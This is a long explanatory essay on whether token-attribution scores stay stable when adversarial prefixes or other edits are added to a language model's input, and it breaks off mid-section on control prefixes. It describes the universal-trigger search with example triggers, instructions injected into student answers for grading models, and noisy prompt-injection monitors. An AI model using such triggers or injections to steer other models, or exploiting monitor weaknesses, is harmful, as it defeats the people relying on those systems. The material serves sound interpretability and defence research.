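# The stability of token attributions under adversarial input changes

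## What a token attribution is and what an adversarial prefix does to it

A token attribution is a score that estimates how much one piece of a language model's input contributed to a particular output. When every piece has a score, an analyst can rank them by influence, and a product can highlight the highest-scoring word as the reason for a decision. *DeltaTrace* (2026) proposes one way of computing these scores so that people who use models to support their decisions can trace a response back to the words behind it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, considers more specialised users, such as an engineer who wants to know whether an invented detail in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, or a safety researcher looking for the part of an input that triggered a harmful reply.

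People who use token attributions have a problem if someone else can write part of the input. An attacker who adds a few words may change the model's answer. The added words may also change which token ranks highest in the attribution, or take the top ranks themselves. Researchers can measure how often this happens, but understanding the measurements requires a little background on how a language model produces an answer.

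### How a language model produces a label

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" and "the" are likely to follow "so long and thanks for", but "of" is not. To write text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again.

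Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, often with the space attached. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. The film reviews below consist mostly of short, common words, so thinking of tokens as words causes little error.

Most language models in use today work from left to right. The computation at any token can draw on that token and on the ones before it, never on the ones after. (BERT and its relatives, an older family that people still use for classification, draw on both sides.) The part of the network that brings in information from other tokens is attention. At each token the model compares that token with itself and with every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the tokens'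 vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for them inside the network, in proportion to the weights. The transformer chapter of Jurafsky and Martin gives a simplified version:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summing over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector for token j, αᵢⱼ is the weight on it, and aᵢ is the result at token i. A real model does this many times in parallel and repeats the process through a stack of layers. By the upper layers, each vector already mixes information from many tokens, so αᵢⱼ can't be read directly as an importance score for token j. A large weight on the vector at "bad" need not mean that the word "bad" mattered.

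Two features of this design matter when someone adds a prefix. First, the computation at every later token, right up to the answer, can use the prefix. Second, the model explicitly encodes the order of the tokens. In the simplest scheme, which GPT-2 uses, the model adds a vector that encodes each token's position to the token's own vector, so the same word enters the network as a different vector in fourth place than in seventh.

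A language model can classify text by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word is the predicted label. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) uses a similar input format. Each input contains the review, then a fixed question that describes the task, then a special marker that separates the question from the label. The label is a single token. The output position is where the model produces this token, directly after processing the marker.

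Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, compute the confidence of Qwen and Llama models from the next-token distribution. They take the probability of each permitted label, rescale these probabilities to sum to one, and use the highest as the model's confidence.

A left-to-right model makes a prediction at every position, not only at the output position. Yang and Liu ask which earlier tokens mattered for each of these predictions. For most practical purposes, though, people want the label explained.

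### What the scores claim

A model might classify the review "this is so bad." as "negative". An attribution method might then return these invented scores: 0.08 for "this", 0.07 for "is", 0.20 for "so", 0.55 for "bad" and 0.10 for the full stop. The question and the marker would also get scores, but this example omits them for simplicity. The top token, the one with the highest score, is "bad". According to the method, "bad" did more than any other token in the review to produce the verdict.

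For some methods that claim is literal. Zhang and colleagues remove one word, run the model again and record how far its confidence in the original label falls. If the confidence is 0.96 with "bad" in place and 0.58 without it, "bad" scores 0.38. Yang and Liu instead compute scores from the model's attention weights and gradients, then rescale the scores at each position to sum to one, as the invented scores do.

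The claim is about the model, not the review. If the model's output depended mostly on the full stop, a correct attribution would rank the full stop first, even though any reader would agree that "bad" expresses the judgement. The claim is also about one particular output. Nguyen's main argument is that an attribution score has no meaning until someone specifies the output it explains. The ranking of the tokens is more trustworthy than their exact scores. Yang and Liu say that their scores are not a gold standard of importance, and they use only the ranking in their statistics.

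### Three tokens in front

Yang and Liu added the prefix "lifts mates who" to this review, making the input "lifts mates who this is so bad." The predicted sentiment changed from negative to positive.

The added words mean nothing in that context and would not change a human reader's mind. Such a sequence of tokens is called a trigger, or adversarial prefix, and attackers find it by automated search. The same three words also changed the model's verdict on "it treats women like idiots." and "it 's just filler." from negative to positive. Another trigger, "grades lame Invalid", changed its verdict on a "beautifully observed, miraculously unsentimental comedy-drama" from positive to negative. In Yang and Liu's tests on a standard set of film reviews, triggers reduced the model's accuracy from 92.48% to 5.05%. Random guessing would score about 50%.

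The model was GPT-2 medium, which Yang and Liu had adapted to the task with a tuned prefix, a set of trained vectors placed before the input while the model's own parameters stay fixed. A tuned prefix is easy to confuse with a trigger because both go in front of the text, but the system's developer adds the tuned prefix, while an attacker adds the trigger.

The review alone is the clean input, the review with the trigger is the attacked input, and the two make a pair. The scores for such a pair might look like this, again with invented numbers.

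| Token | Place in clean input | Clean score | Place in attacked input | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lifts | – | – | 1 | 0.30 |
| mates | – | – | 2 | 0.10 |
| who | – | – | 3 | 0.12 |
| this | 1 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.05 |
| is | 2 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.05 |
| so | 3 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.10 |
| bad | 4 | 0.55 | 7 | 0.22 |
| . | 5 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.06 |

The prefix moves every original token three positions to the right. Matching tokens by position would pair "bad", fourth in the clean input, with "this", fourth in the attacked one, so anyone comparing the two inputs first has to subtract three from each position in the attacked one. The shift also affects the model's computation, which uses token positions. Three harmless tokens would cause the same shift, so some of the change in the scores may not come from the prefix's adversarial content.

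The total is also split among more tokens. If all tokens counted equally, each would have 0.20 in the clean input and 0.125 in the attacked one. Most of the fall of "bad" from 0.55 to 0.22 occurs because the trigger takes 0.52 of the total. If the review's own tokens had split the remaining 0.48 in their old proportions, "bad" would still have fallen to about 0.26. This is a good reason to compare ranks before sizes.

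Finally, the model's answer has changed. If the method scores whichever label wins, the clean column shows attributions for "negative" and the attacked column shows attributions for "positive". If "lifts" caused the wrong verdict, an accurate attribution should rank "lifts" first, and a method that still ranked "bad" first would be stable but wrong. A change of top token can come from the model or from the attribution method, and the two columns alone aren't enough to tell which.

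### Three separate questions

People often speak of a model as "robust" without saying which of these they have in mind:

1. Does the answer stay the same? This takes only the two labels and no attribution at all.
2. Does the top token stay the same, once one has allowed for the shift? The usual word for this is agreement.
3. How much importance goes to the trigger? Yang and Liu call this distraction.

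In the invented pair, the verdict flips, "lifts" replaces "bad", and more than half of the importance falls on the attacker's words. These three changes occur together here, but the evidence is against using one number to represent them all.

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest figures on how often the most important token changes when the model's answer doesn't. They altered texts with typos, deleted words, reordered words, synonyms and round-trip translation, and checked whether the most important word changed. For BERT, it changed in 47.5% of all cases and in 47.1% of those where the predicted label stayed the same. An unchanged label is therefore almost no evidence that BERT's most important word is unchanged too. These alterations weren't adversarial, so the exact figures may not carry over to triggers, but a deliberate attack seems unlikely to make the label a better guide to whether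 the top word changed.

An attack can also change agreement without changing distraction, or the reverse. If "bad" kept a score of 0.28 in the attacked input while each of the three trigger tokens got 0.20, the top token would stay the same, but the trigger would hold 0.60 of the total. In the opposite case, the top token changes from "bad" to "so" while the trigger gets almost nothing. Yang and Liu measured a similar mismatch when one version of their defence reduced the importance of the trigger but made the top token less stable.

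Measuring agreement requires both the original input and the attacked one, but we can measure distraction from the attacked input alone if we know which tokens the attacker wrote.

### Who needs the answers

People who show highlighted words as reasons for a decision mainly need the highlights to stay the same when the decision does. Zhang and colleagues work at Workday, which makes finance and personnel software, and they have in mind classifiers that screen for risk, check policy compliance and route support tickets. If a small edit to a record leaves the decision unchanged but moves the highlight to another word, an auditor comparing the two versions finds two different reasons for the same decision. This damages trust and could complicate compliance with rules that call for consistent, traceable rationales. Zhang and colleagues track only the top word because it is the most prominent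 element in the usual explanation displays.

People who try to detect prompt injection care mostly about where in the input the importance goes. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model processes for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. Hung and colleagues built a detector called Attention Tracker in 2025 after observing that, under such an attack, attention shifts from the user's task to the injected data. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the same detector on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that first estimates which pieces of the context mattered most for the agent's next action. The monitor averages the attention from the action's tokens to each context token, but the paper warns that the result is noisy, with some tokens of a malicious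 instruction getting low weights. A deployed detector has no clean version of the input for comparison and no labels marking the attacker's words, so it has to infer which text might be responsible from an unusual distribution of importance.

Some researchers also study why a defence works. Accuracy under attack shows that a defence helps, but not whether the model no longer relies on the attacker's words or reaches the right label some other way. Yang and Liu therefore measured agreement and distraction as well as accuracy.

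*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a more recent study of attacks on automatic grading, suggests some caution about such explanations. In these attacks, a student's answer contains an instruction to the grading model. The injected instruction reduced attention to the sentences of the grading rubric by about 0.001, from a normal range of 0.005 to 0.015, while other regions lost only about 0.0002. A protective instruction in the prompt brought attention to the rubric back above attention to the injected text. However, when the study compared several protective instructions, they differed greatly in how well they stopped the attack, even though all of them reduced attention to the injected text.

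## Choosing the attribution method and the output to explain

Explaining a different output or using a different attribution method can change which token scores highest, even when the text and the model stay the same. Anyone comparing a clean input with an attacked one therefore has to choose the output and the method first, and use the same ones for both inputs. Otherwise, part of the measured change will come from those choices rather than from the attack.

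### Which output the scores explain

Nguyen demonstrates the first choice with a short translation. A model receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and outputs "Le chien est noir." Nguyen applies one attribution method, integrated gradients (explained below), to the same model and text under three settings.

In the first setting, the output to explain is the word "noir", and every token before it can receive a score, including the French words that the model has just written. Most of the importance falls on "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. In the second setting the output is still "noir", but only the tokens of the prompt can receive a score. The French words stay in the input and go on affecting the prediction, but they get no credit for it. Now "black" comes out on top. The third setting explains the whole French sentence, again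 with only the prompt's tokens eligible. The quantity to explain is then the log-probability of the sentence, which is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y₁…y_T | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Any token of the answer can add to a prompt word's importance, so the attribution map differs again.

All three maps are legitimate, but they measure different things and are easy to confuse. Nguyen's example is a summary that contains an invented detail. An attribution over everything before that detail gives most of the weight to the preceding words of the summary and little to the source document. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from this that the document had nothing to do with the error, since the document also helped to shape those preceding words. To learn about the document's influence, a practitioner should hold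 the earlier words of the summary fixed and score only the document's tokens.

A classifier that answers with a single token avoids much of this difficulty, though some decisions remain. The model writes nothing before the label, so the next token is the whole answer. If a label has several tokens, we need a rule for combining them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding their log-probabilities.

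Studies differ in which tokens they rank. Zhang and colleagues score only the words of the text, not the fixed wording of the prompt. Yang and Liu rank every token visible at a given position, so a word of the fixed question could in principle outrank every word of the review.

Another choice is which label to explain. Both groups explain whichever label the model predicts for each input, so the clean and attacked scores explain different labels whenever a trigger flips the prediction. The alternative is to fix the label from the clean input and measure which word most supports "negative" in both cases. Explaining the predicted label makes sense for studying highlighted reasons, because a user sees the reason for the prediction the system actually made. Fixing the label is better for testing whether "bad" still counts against the film. A study should state which label it explains, because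 the two methods can give different top tokens on the same attacked input.

The last decision is whether to explain only the label or, as Yang and Liu do, the prediction at every position. After their model has read "this is so", the scores estimate which earlier tokens made the next word, "bad", likely. These scores have little to do with sentiment. In a review followed by a question, only one position concerns the label, so an average over all positions mostly reflects how the model predicts ordinary text. Such an average can show whether a trigger disturbs the model's processing throughout, and it yields many comparisons from each review, but it is little evidence of whether the reason for a label is stable.

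### Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and LIME

Leave-one-out is the word-removal method that Zhang and colleagues use. If ŷ is the label that the model predicts for the full text x, the score of word wᵢ is

Imp(wᵢ) = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without wᵢ)

A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion. If the full stop counts as a word, "this is so bad." takes six runs, and the same review behind a three-word trigger takes nine. A negative score means that deleting the word raised the model's confidence. The method needs only the model's probabilities, so it works on a model that can be reached only through a company's interface. Zhang and colleagues chose it for that reason.

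Scoring a word by deleting it and measuring the fall in the model's confidence has a few weaknesses. Deletion can leave text unlike the model's usual input, such as "this is so .", and the broken grammar may cause some of the fall. It also moves every later word one place to the left. The most serious problem is that words that duplicate each other can score too low. If a review calls a film both "bad" and "awful", removing either word leaves the other to indicate that the review is negative, so both may score close to zero.

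Integrated gradients works from inside the model. A gradient measures how fast an output rises as one of the input's numbers increases. A single gradient at the actual input can mislead, because a model that is already almost certain barely reacts to small changes. The method therefore starts from a neutral input, the baseline, and moves in a straight line towards the real one, collecting gradients on the way. Writing f for the output to explain, x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the score for one number in the input is

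IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A token enters the model as a vector of many numbers, so its score is the sum over them. In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and leave-one-out doesn't have it. Two invented models, each with a two-word input, illustrate how the methods differ. Each word has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the baseline is an empty text.

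| How the output depends on the words | Leave-one-out scores | Integrated gradients scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both words are necessary: f = x₁x₂ | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Either word is enough: f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

In the second row, leave-one-out would rank a third word first if that word had even a slight effect of its own, although the prediction depends on the other two. Integrated gradients would still rank those two first, in an exact tie.

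The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common options, including a vector of zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and, for text, a paraphrase. Adversarial prefixes complicate the choice because the trigger's tokens also need a baseline. If the baseline blanks out both the trigger and the review, the scores divide the credit among all the tokens. If it leaves the trigger in place, the scores show only what the review contributes once the trigger is there, and the trigger can't receive any importance.

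LIME, like leave-one-out, alters the input and observes the output. It creates many variants of the text with random sets of words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's confidence from which words are present. Variants close to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's weight in the sum is its score. Because the variants are random, a second run can produce a different top word for the same input unless the analyst fixes the random seed. Zhang and colleagues compared LIME with leave-one-out on BERT and found that LIME's top word was even less stable.

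Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method carries assumptions and that the results mean little without them. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). So a top token from leave-one-out on the clean input is not comparable with a top token from integrated gradients on the attacked one, and a flip rate measured with one method may not hold for another. If the budget allows, it seems worth running two unrelated methods and checking whether the same system is more stable under both.

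### The gradient-times-attention score

Yang and Liu's own method uses the attention weights in the model's final layer, together with gradients. It starts with a decision function, the number whose causes the scores are supposed to describe. At the output position o, this is the probability of the winning label, counting only the permitted labels:

d_o = exp(maxᵢ zᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the model's logit for label i, its raw score before conversion to a probability. At each earlier position k, the decision function d_k is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, this time over the whole vocabulary. The complete decision function d is the sum of all these terms.

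The next step looks at each attention weight. Each of a layer's parallel attention computations is a head. Let aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ be the weight that head h gives to token j when the model is at position i. Its importance is the gradient of the decision function with respect to the weight, times the weight:

Iᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ = (∂d/∂aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾) × aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

To a first approximation, this product is the amount by which d would fall if that weight alone dropped to zero, so it resembles leave-one-out applied to one connection inside the network. In the final layer, the weights at position i affect only the prediction at position i. Summing the decision functions therefore keeps each position's scores separate, and one backward pass computes them all. An analyst who cares only about the label needs only the scores at the output position.

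Finally, Yang and Liu average the products over the heads, subtract the smallest value at each position so that nothing is negative, and divide by the total so that the scores sum to one:

I′ᵢⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ Iᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾, Îᵢⱼ = I′ᵢⱼ − minⱼ I′ᵢⱼ, Iᵢⱼ = Îᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Îᵢⱼ

where H is the number of heads. The last two steps preserve the order of the tokens but not the proportions between them. The invented numbers below show how badly the proportions can suffer when an attacker adds a token that happens to score far below the rest.

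| Token | Average over heads | Final score | Final score with the added token |
|---|---|---|---|
| this | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| is | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| so | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| bad | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| . | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| added token | −0.12 | – | 0.00 |

The averages for the review's own tokens are the same in both cases, and so is their ranking within the review, but the final score of "bad" falls from 0.50 to 0.29. This is one good reason to trust only the ordering. Yang and Liu give another, from Serrano and Smith (2019): the score predicts the order of importance more reliably than attention weights do. Serrano and Smith devised the original decision function for the older hierarchical attention network, so this support for using it on GPT-2 is somewhat indirect.

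Raw attention weights are a weaker guide because a weight measures only how much of a vector the model takes, not how the vector affects the answer. A very short vector can have a large weight and still change the answer little. The weight also doesn't show whether the vector supports or opposes the answer, so a vector that favours "positive" can have a large weight even when the verdict is "negative". Multiplying the weight by the gradient corrects for both problems.

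Yang and Liu warn that their attention maps don't correct for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers. The same must be true of their importance score, which uses the same weights. Even if "bad" still ranks first in an attacked input, the vector at that position may contain a good deal of information from the trigger. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because it deletes the word before the first layer.

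The choice of method often depends on access, because gradients and attention weights are available only to someone who has the model itself. For them, the gradient-times-attention score takes little compute, with one run and one gradient computation per input, and can be compared directly with Yang and Liu's figures. Customers of a hosted model have to use leave-one-out or LIME. For the narrow question of which word supported a label, leave-one-out is probably the better choice even for those with full access, because its units are plain probabilities and its results are easy to check.

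### Attention sinks and the first position

A more specific problem with attention is that, in most language models, one token near the start draws a large share of it, whatever the token means. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls such a token an attention sink, defined as one that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. It reports that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost 80% of all attention went to the start token, a special token that some models place before every text.

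Attention sinks probably form because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token has useful information for that head. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the start token, whose vector in that head is so short that the attention adds almost nothing. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models without the requirement that weights sum to one, and no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

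The attention sink at the first token depends little on the meaning of the text. Gu and colleagues counted the heads in which the first token gets more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In GPT2-XL, the share of such heads was 77.00% for natural text and 70.29% for random tokens. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model depends on the first token's position rather than on which word it is. Tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563. Blanking out the first position's token vector while keeping its position vector left 99.7% of this attention in place. Replacing its position vector with that of the second position left only 3.0%.

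An adversarial prefix changes which word comes first, which can change the attention sink. Suppose a model has no start token and an analyst ranks tokens by raw attention. In "this is so bad." the sink is "this". In "lifts mates who this is so bad." the sink is "lifts". An attacker's word now leads the ranking, but any three harmless words at the start would also have displaced "this". The analyst would record a loss of agreement and high distraction, both largely due to position.

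If a start token comes first and the trigger goes in after it, the start token can remain the sink in both inputs. It should then be excluded from the ranking. Left in, it would be the top token of nearly every clean input and nearly every attacked one, and the resulting agreement would be close to perfect and quite meaningless. (It also stays where it is when the trigger moves the review to the right, so subtracting the trigger's length from its position would turn the perfect agreement into constant disagreement.)

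Models differ in what happens when the start token is missing. Peng, Li and colleagues (*What Makes Position Zero Special?*, 2026) removed it from several models and counted heads the same way Gu and colleagues did.

| Model | Heads with a sink on the first position, with a start token | Without a start token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 93.69% | 89.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from the third layer on | 95.39% | 95.35% |
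| Mistral-7B, all layers | 87.45% | 1.87% |

Llama rebuilds the sink within two layers, on whichever token now comes first. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the left-to-right design. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector stays unmixed, and the next parts of the network detect the unmixed vector and amplify it. Mistral doesn't rebuild the sink. Its attention covers only a limited window of recent text, so the start token often dropped out of view during training. Peng and colleagues think the model therefore came to depend on the start token itself and never learned to use the first position. Qwen and Pythia models don't use a start token, so the first word of an attacker's text is a natural candidate for the sink.

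Barbero and colleagues found the same dependence on training in small models they built. When a start token had always come first in training, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the model's prediction error (loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. When training had used no start token, 65.15% of heads had a sink on whichever token came first. An analyst therefore can't predict the behaviour from the architecture alone. It is safer to keep the start token exactly as the deployed system has it in both inputs of a pair.

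Another reason to keep the start token is that a test that silently drops it could make a model look more fragile than it is in use. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks limit how far a change in one token spreads to the others. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in an input to Gemma 7B, the model's internal vectors changed much more without the start token.

Sinks should affect the gradient-times-attention score less than raw attention. The gradient with respect to a weight depends on the vector the weight multiplies, and the sink's vector is short in the models that Gu and colleagues and Barbero and colleagues examined closely. The score also uses only the final layer, where sinks tend to be weaker, as Ran-Milo and colleagues note. In Yang and Liu's experiments, a tuned prefix of ten trained vectors preceded the text in both the clean and the attacked input, so the trigger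 was never in first place, and one of the trained vectors may have served as the sink instead. Their results are therefore less likely to be an artefact of position, but this remains uncertain because the research on sinks deals with ordinary tokens, not trained vectors. A model without a tuned prefix or a start token lacks this protection. A quick check is to put a different word in first place and see whether the high score stays at that position.

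Sinks also affect leave-one-out scores. In a model that builds its sink by position, deleting the first word makes the second word the sink, so the first word's score barely reflects its role as the sink. In a model that depends on its start token, deleting that token would damage every prediction, so it would rank as the most important token in every text, which is another reason to exclude it from the ranking.

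### Near-ties

Even with a well-chosen method, the top-ranked token changes easily when two tokens have nearly equal attribution scores. Such near-ties are common in language because neighbouring words overlap in what they convey. In "extremely poor", both words signal a bad review, and it is not obvious which one a model should rely on more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that overlap of this kind limits any ranking. If two input features carry the same information, training can produce two equally accurate models that each rely more on a different feature. Rankings faithful to these models will put the features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both will be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to call the two features tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof concerns retraining models, not attacking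 inputs, but it explains why some top tokens had no secure rank even before an attack.

Caraker and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, five times to classify film reviews, changing only the random seed. They scored each token by the attention it received, averaged over heads and layers, and checked whether neighbouring tokens kept their order across runs. The order was unstable in 14.5% of adjacent pairs, even with no attack on the text. A pair counts as unstable if its flip rate is above 10%, so one differing run out of five is enough. The 14.5% is therefore not the share of pairs that swap each time the model is retrained. The unstable pairs included "not" and "bad", and "particularly" and "sharp". Training for three passes over the data instead of one gave the same 14.5%.

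The evidence is somewhat thin. The test used raw attention scores and only ten sentences with around sixty adjacent pairs, so 14.5% is eight or nine pairs. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't present it as an extension of their theorem. The rankings across whole sentences were also very similar between runs, with an average correlation of 0.956, so the instability was confined to a few pairs. But "not" and "bad" are the sort of words that compete for the top rank. In a separate test of 50 versions of a much simpler word-count classifier on newsgroup posts, the top word was unstable in 60% of documents.

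A single fixed model produces the same attribution scores for the same input each time, if the computation is deterministic, so its top token is not random. But when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small change in those scores can reverse their order, and a flip rate counts that reversal the same as a drop from first place to last. The problem is worse when comparing two systems from separate training runs, because they may rank nearly tied tokens differently even on clean text.

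The simplest remedy is a fixed rule for exact ties. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the leftmost word, so that arbitrary ordering doesn't inflate the flip rate. That works for the typos and deletions they studied, but an adversarial prefix always comes before the review, so the rule ranks the trigger word first whenever it ties with a review word. Such ties can realistically occur. If a model's confidence rounds to 1.00 whichever word one deletes, every leave-one-out score is zero, and the rule picks the first word, which is "this" in the clean input and "lifts" in the attacked one. For triggers, it would be better to record such inputs as having no top token, or at least to report how many there are.

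A margin handles near-ties, which are much more common than exact ties. The analyst records a change of top token only if the top token leads the runner-up by more than some threshold in both inputs, and reports the rest as undecided. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so showing results for several helps. Margins work well for leave-one-out, where a gap of 0.02 means two percentage points of confidence. They work less well for Yang and Liu's score, because the gap between two words can change when the words themselves have not. In the table of invented scores above, the gap between "bad" and "so" shrinks from 0.25 to 0.07 although nothing about either word has changed.

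Caraker and colleagues offer a way to set the threshold from data, for those who can train several copies of a model. For two features, one takes the gap between their scores in each of M copies and computes

Z = |average gap| / (standard deviation of the gaps / √M)

They treat the order as unreliable if Z is below 1.96 and ask for at least five copies. The cut-off seems lenient for so few copies. If the gaps in five copies were 0.10, 0.04, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, Z would be 2.0 and the pair would pass, although one of the five copies reverses the order. The usual t-test for five values would require about 2.78.

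Random sampling of answers is the remaining source of spurious change. Zhang and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so that a difference between two explanations comes from the inputs and not from chance. This matters most when a system returns only text and no probabilities. Some hosted systems don't let users turn sampling off. In that case, comparing one answer generated with a word in the input to one generated without it provides very little evidence of the word's effect.

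Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, handle such systems by comparing sets of answers. They collect many answers to the original prompt, replace one token with a close neighbour in meaning, and collect many more. If the answers before and after the replacement differ by more than the original answers differ among themselves, the token matters. This gives each token a score and a significance level, but requires many calls per token. The score measures sensitivity to a substitution, so a token that is vital to the answer can still score low if its near-synonyms produce the same answer. For example, "bad" might score low because "poor" leads to the same verdict. These rankings therefore shouldn't be mixed with those from leave-one-out.

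## Choosing the input changes and their controls

A stability figure holds only for the changes that someone tried. Yang and Liu attacked GPT-2 medium in five ways, with one tuned prefix for film reviews and another for news topics. The accuracy left after each attack, in per cent, varied widely:

| Attack | What it does to the text | Film reviews (2 labels) | News topics (4 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
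| None | – | 92.48 | 86.42 |
| PWWS | Swaps words | 16.64 | 43.00 |
| VIPER | Swaps characters for similar-looking ones | 1.92 | 24.55 |
| SCPN | Paraphrases the sentence | 31.58 | 43.20 |
| TextBugger | Swaps words and alters characters | 8.84 | 43.22 |
| Trigger | Adds the same three tokens in front | 5.05 | 52.20 |

The trigger was the second most damaging attack on the reviews and the least damaging on the news. Training against one attack helped against some of the others, but hardly at all against triggers. After 100 passes of training on reviews with swapped words, accuracy rose to 56.62% under word swaps and 45.14% under TextBugger, but only to 7.91% under triggers. After training on paraphrases, accuracy under triggers was 2.69%, lower than without that training. There is little reason to expect attributions to generalise better than accuracy.

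### Purpose and form

It helps to sort input changes by their purpose. Some attackers use triggers to change the answer. Others want to change the explanation while keeping the answer the same, for instance to hide the real reason for a decision from an auditor. Often a change has no purpose and is just a typo or a paraphrase. Such changes can be used to estimate how stable the top token is in everyday use, but they are a poor guide to the worst case, which is what matters when an outsider can write part of the input.

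Results for different kinds of noise also shouldn't be averaged together. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of change to Wikipedia passages and compared GPT-2's continuations with those it wrote for the clean passages. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, keyboard typos at a 5% rate produced a difference of 0.51, while synonyms at the same rate produced only 0.13. Part of the gap arises because a 5% chance of a typo in each character changes about 23% of five-letter words, whereas a 5% synonym rate changes at most 5% of words.

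The form of the change affects how easily the analyst can match tokens between the two inputs. Text added in front keeps every original word, so the analyst can match tokens by subtracting the length of the addition from their new positions. Edits inside the text can remove the word whose rank is in question. In one of Yang and Liu's examples, TextBugger turned "one from the heart ." into "One from te hart ." If "heart" was the top token, the attacked input no longer contains it, and the analyst has to decide whether "hart" counts as the same word. A misspelling can also split into several tokens. Chan and colleagues cut both versions of a passage to 128 tokens, but they warn that equal length doesn't restore the match between tokens.

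For edits, it seems best to match whole words and to report separately the cases where the edit changed the top word. Added text complicates matching only slightly. GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so "this" at the start of a review and "this" after a trigger may be different tokens.

### Universal adversarial triggers

Many earlier attacks on text classifiers fitted a new change to each input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short string that would work in front of any input. Writing x for a text, t for the trigger and ỹ for the label the attacker wants, the search looks for

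t* = argminₜ Eₓ [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

where f(t; x) is the model's output for the text with the trigger in front, L is a loss that is small when the model favours ỹ, and E is the average over a set of example texts. The search begins with filler such as "the the the". Gradients then indicate which replacement tokens should lower the loss most, and the search swaps them in over many batches of examples. It needs full access to some model, but once the trigger exists anyone can paste it in front of a text.

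The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" on film reviews from the same collection that Yang and Liu later used. These three words cut the accuracy of a small recurrent network on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

Wallace and colleagues kept words that express sentiment out of the search. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) show why in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. They ran the same algorithm and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. But a human reader might well take those words as part of the verdict, so an attribution that ranked "lifeless" first would arguably be correct. One of Yang and Liu's triggers, "grades lame Invalid", has a milder version of this problem because "lame" is an ordinary word of criticism. Similarly, *Accountable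 and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) reports that triggers fooled a fact-checking model less when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

Even a trigger without such words can work for an understandable reason. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of second sentences that did follow from the first, one model labelled 99.43% of them as contradictions. The model had learned a shortcut, because "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. An attribution that ranked "nobody" first would therefore be right.

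### Control prefixes

Suppose adding a three-token trigger to the front of each review changes the token with the highest attribution in 60 of 100 reviews. Some of those changes might have happened with any three tokens, and controls provide an estimate of how many.

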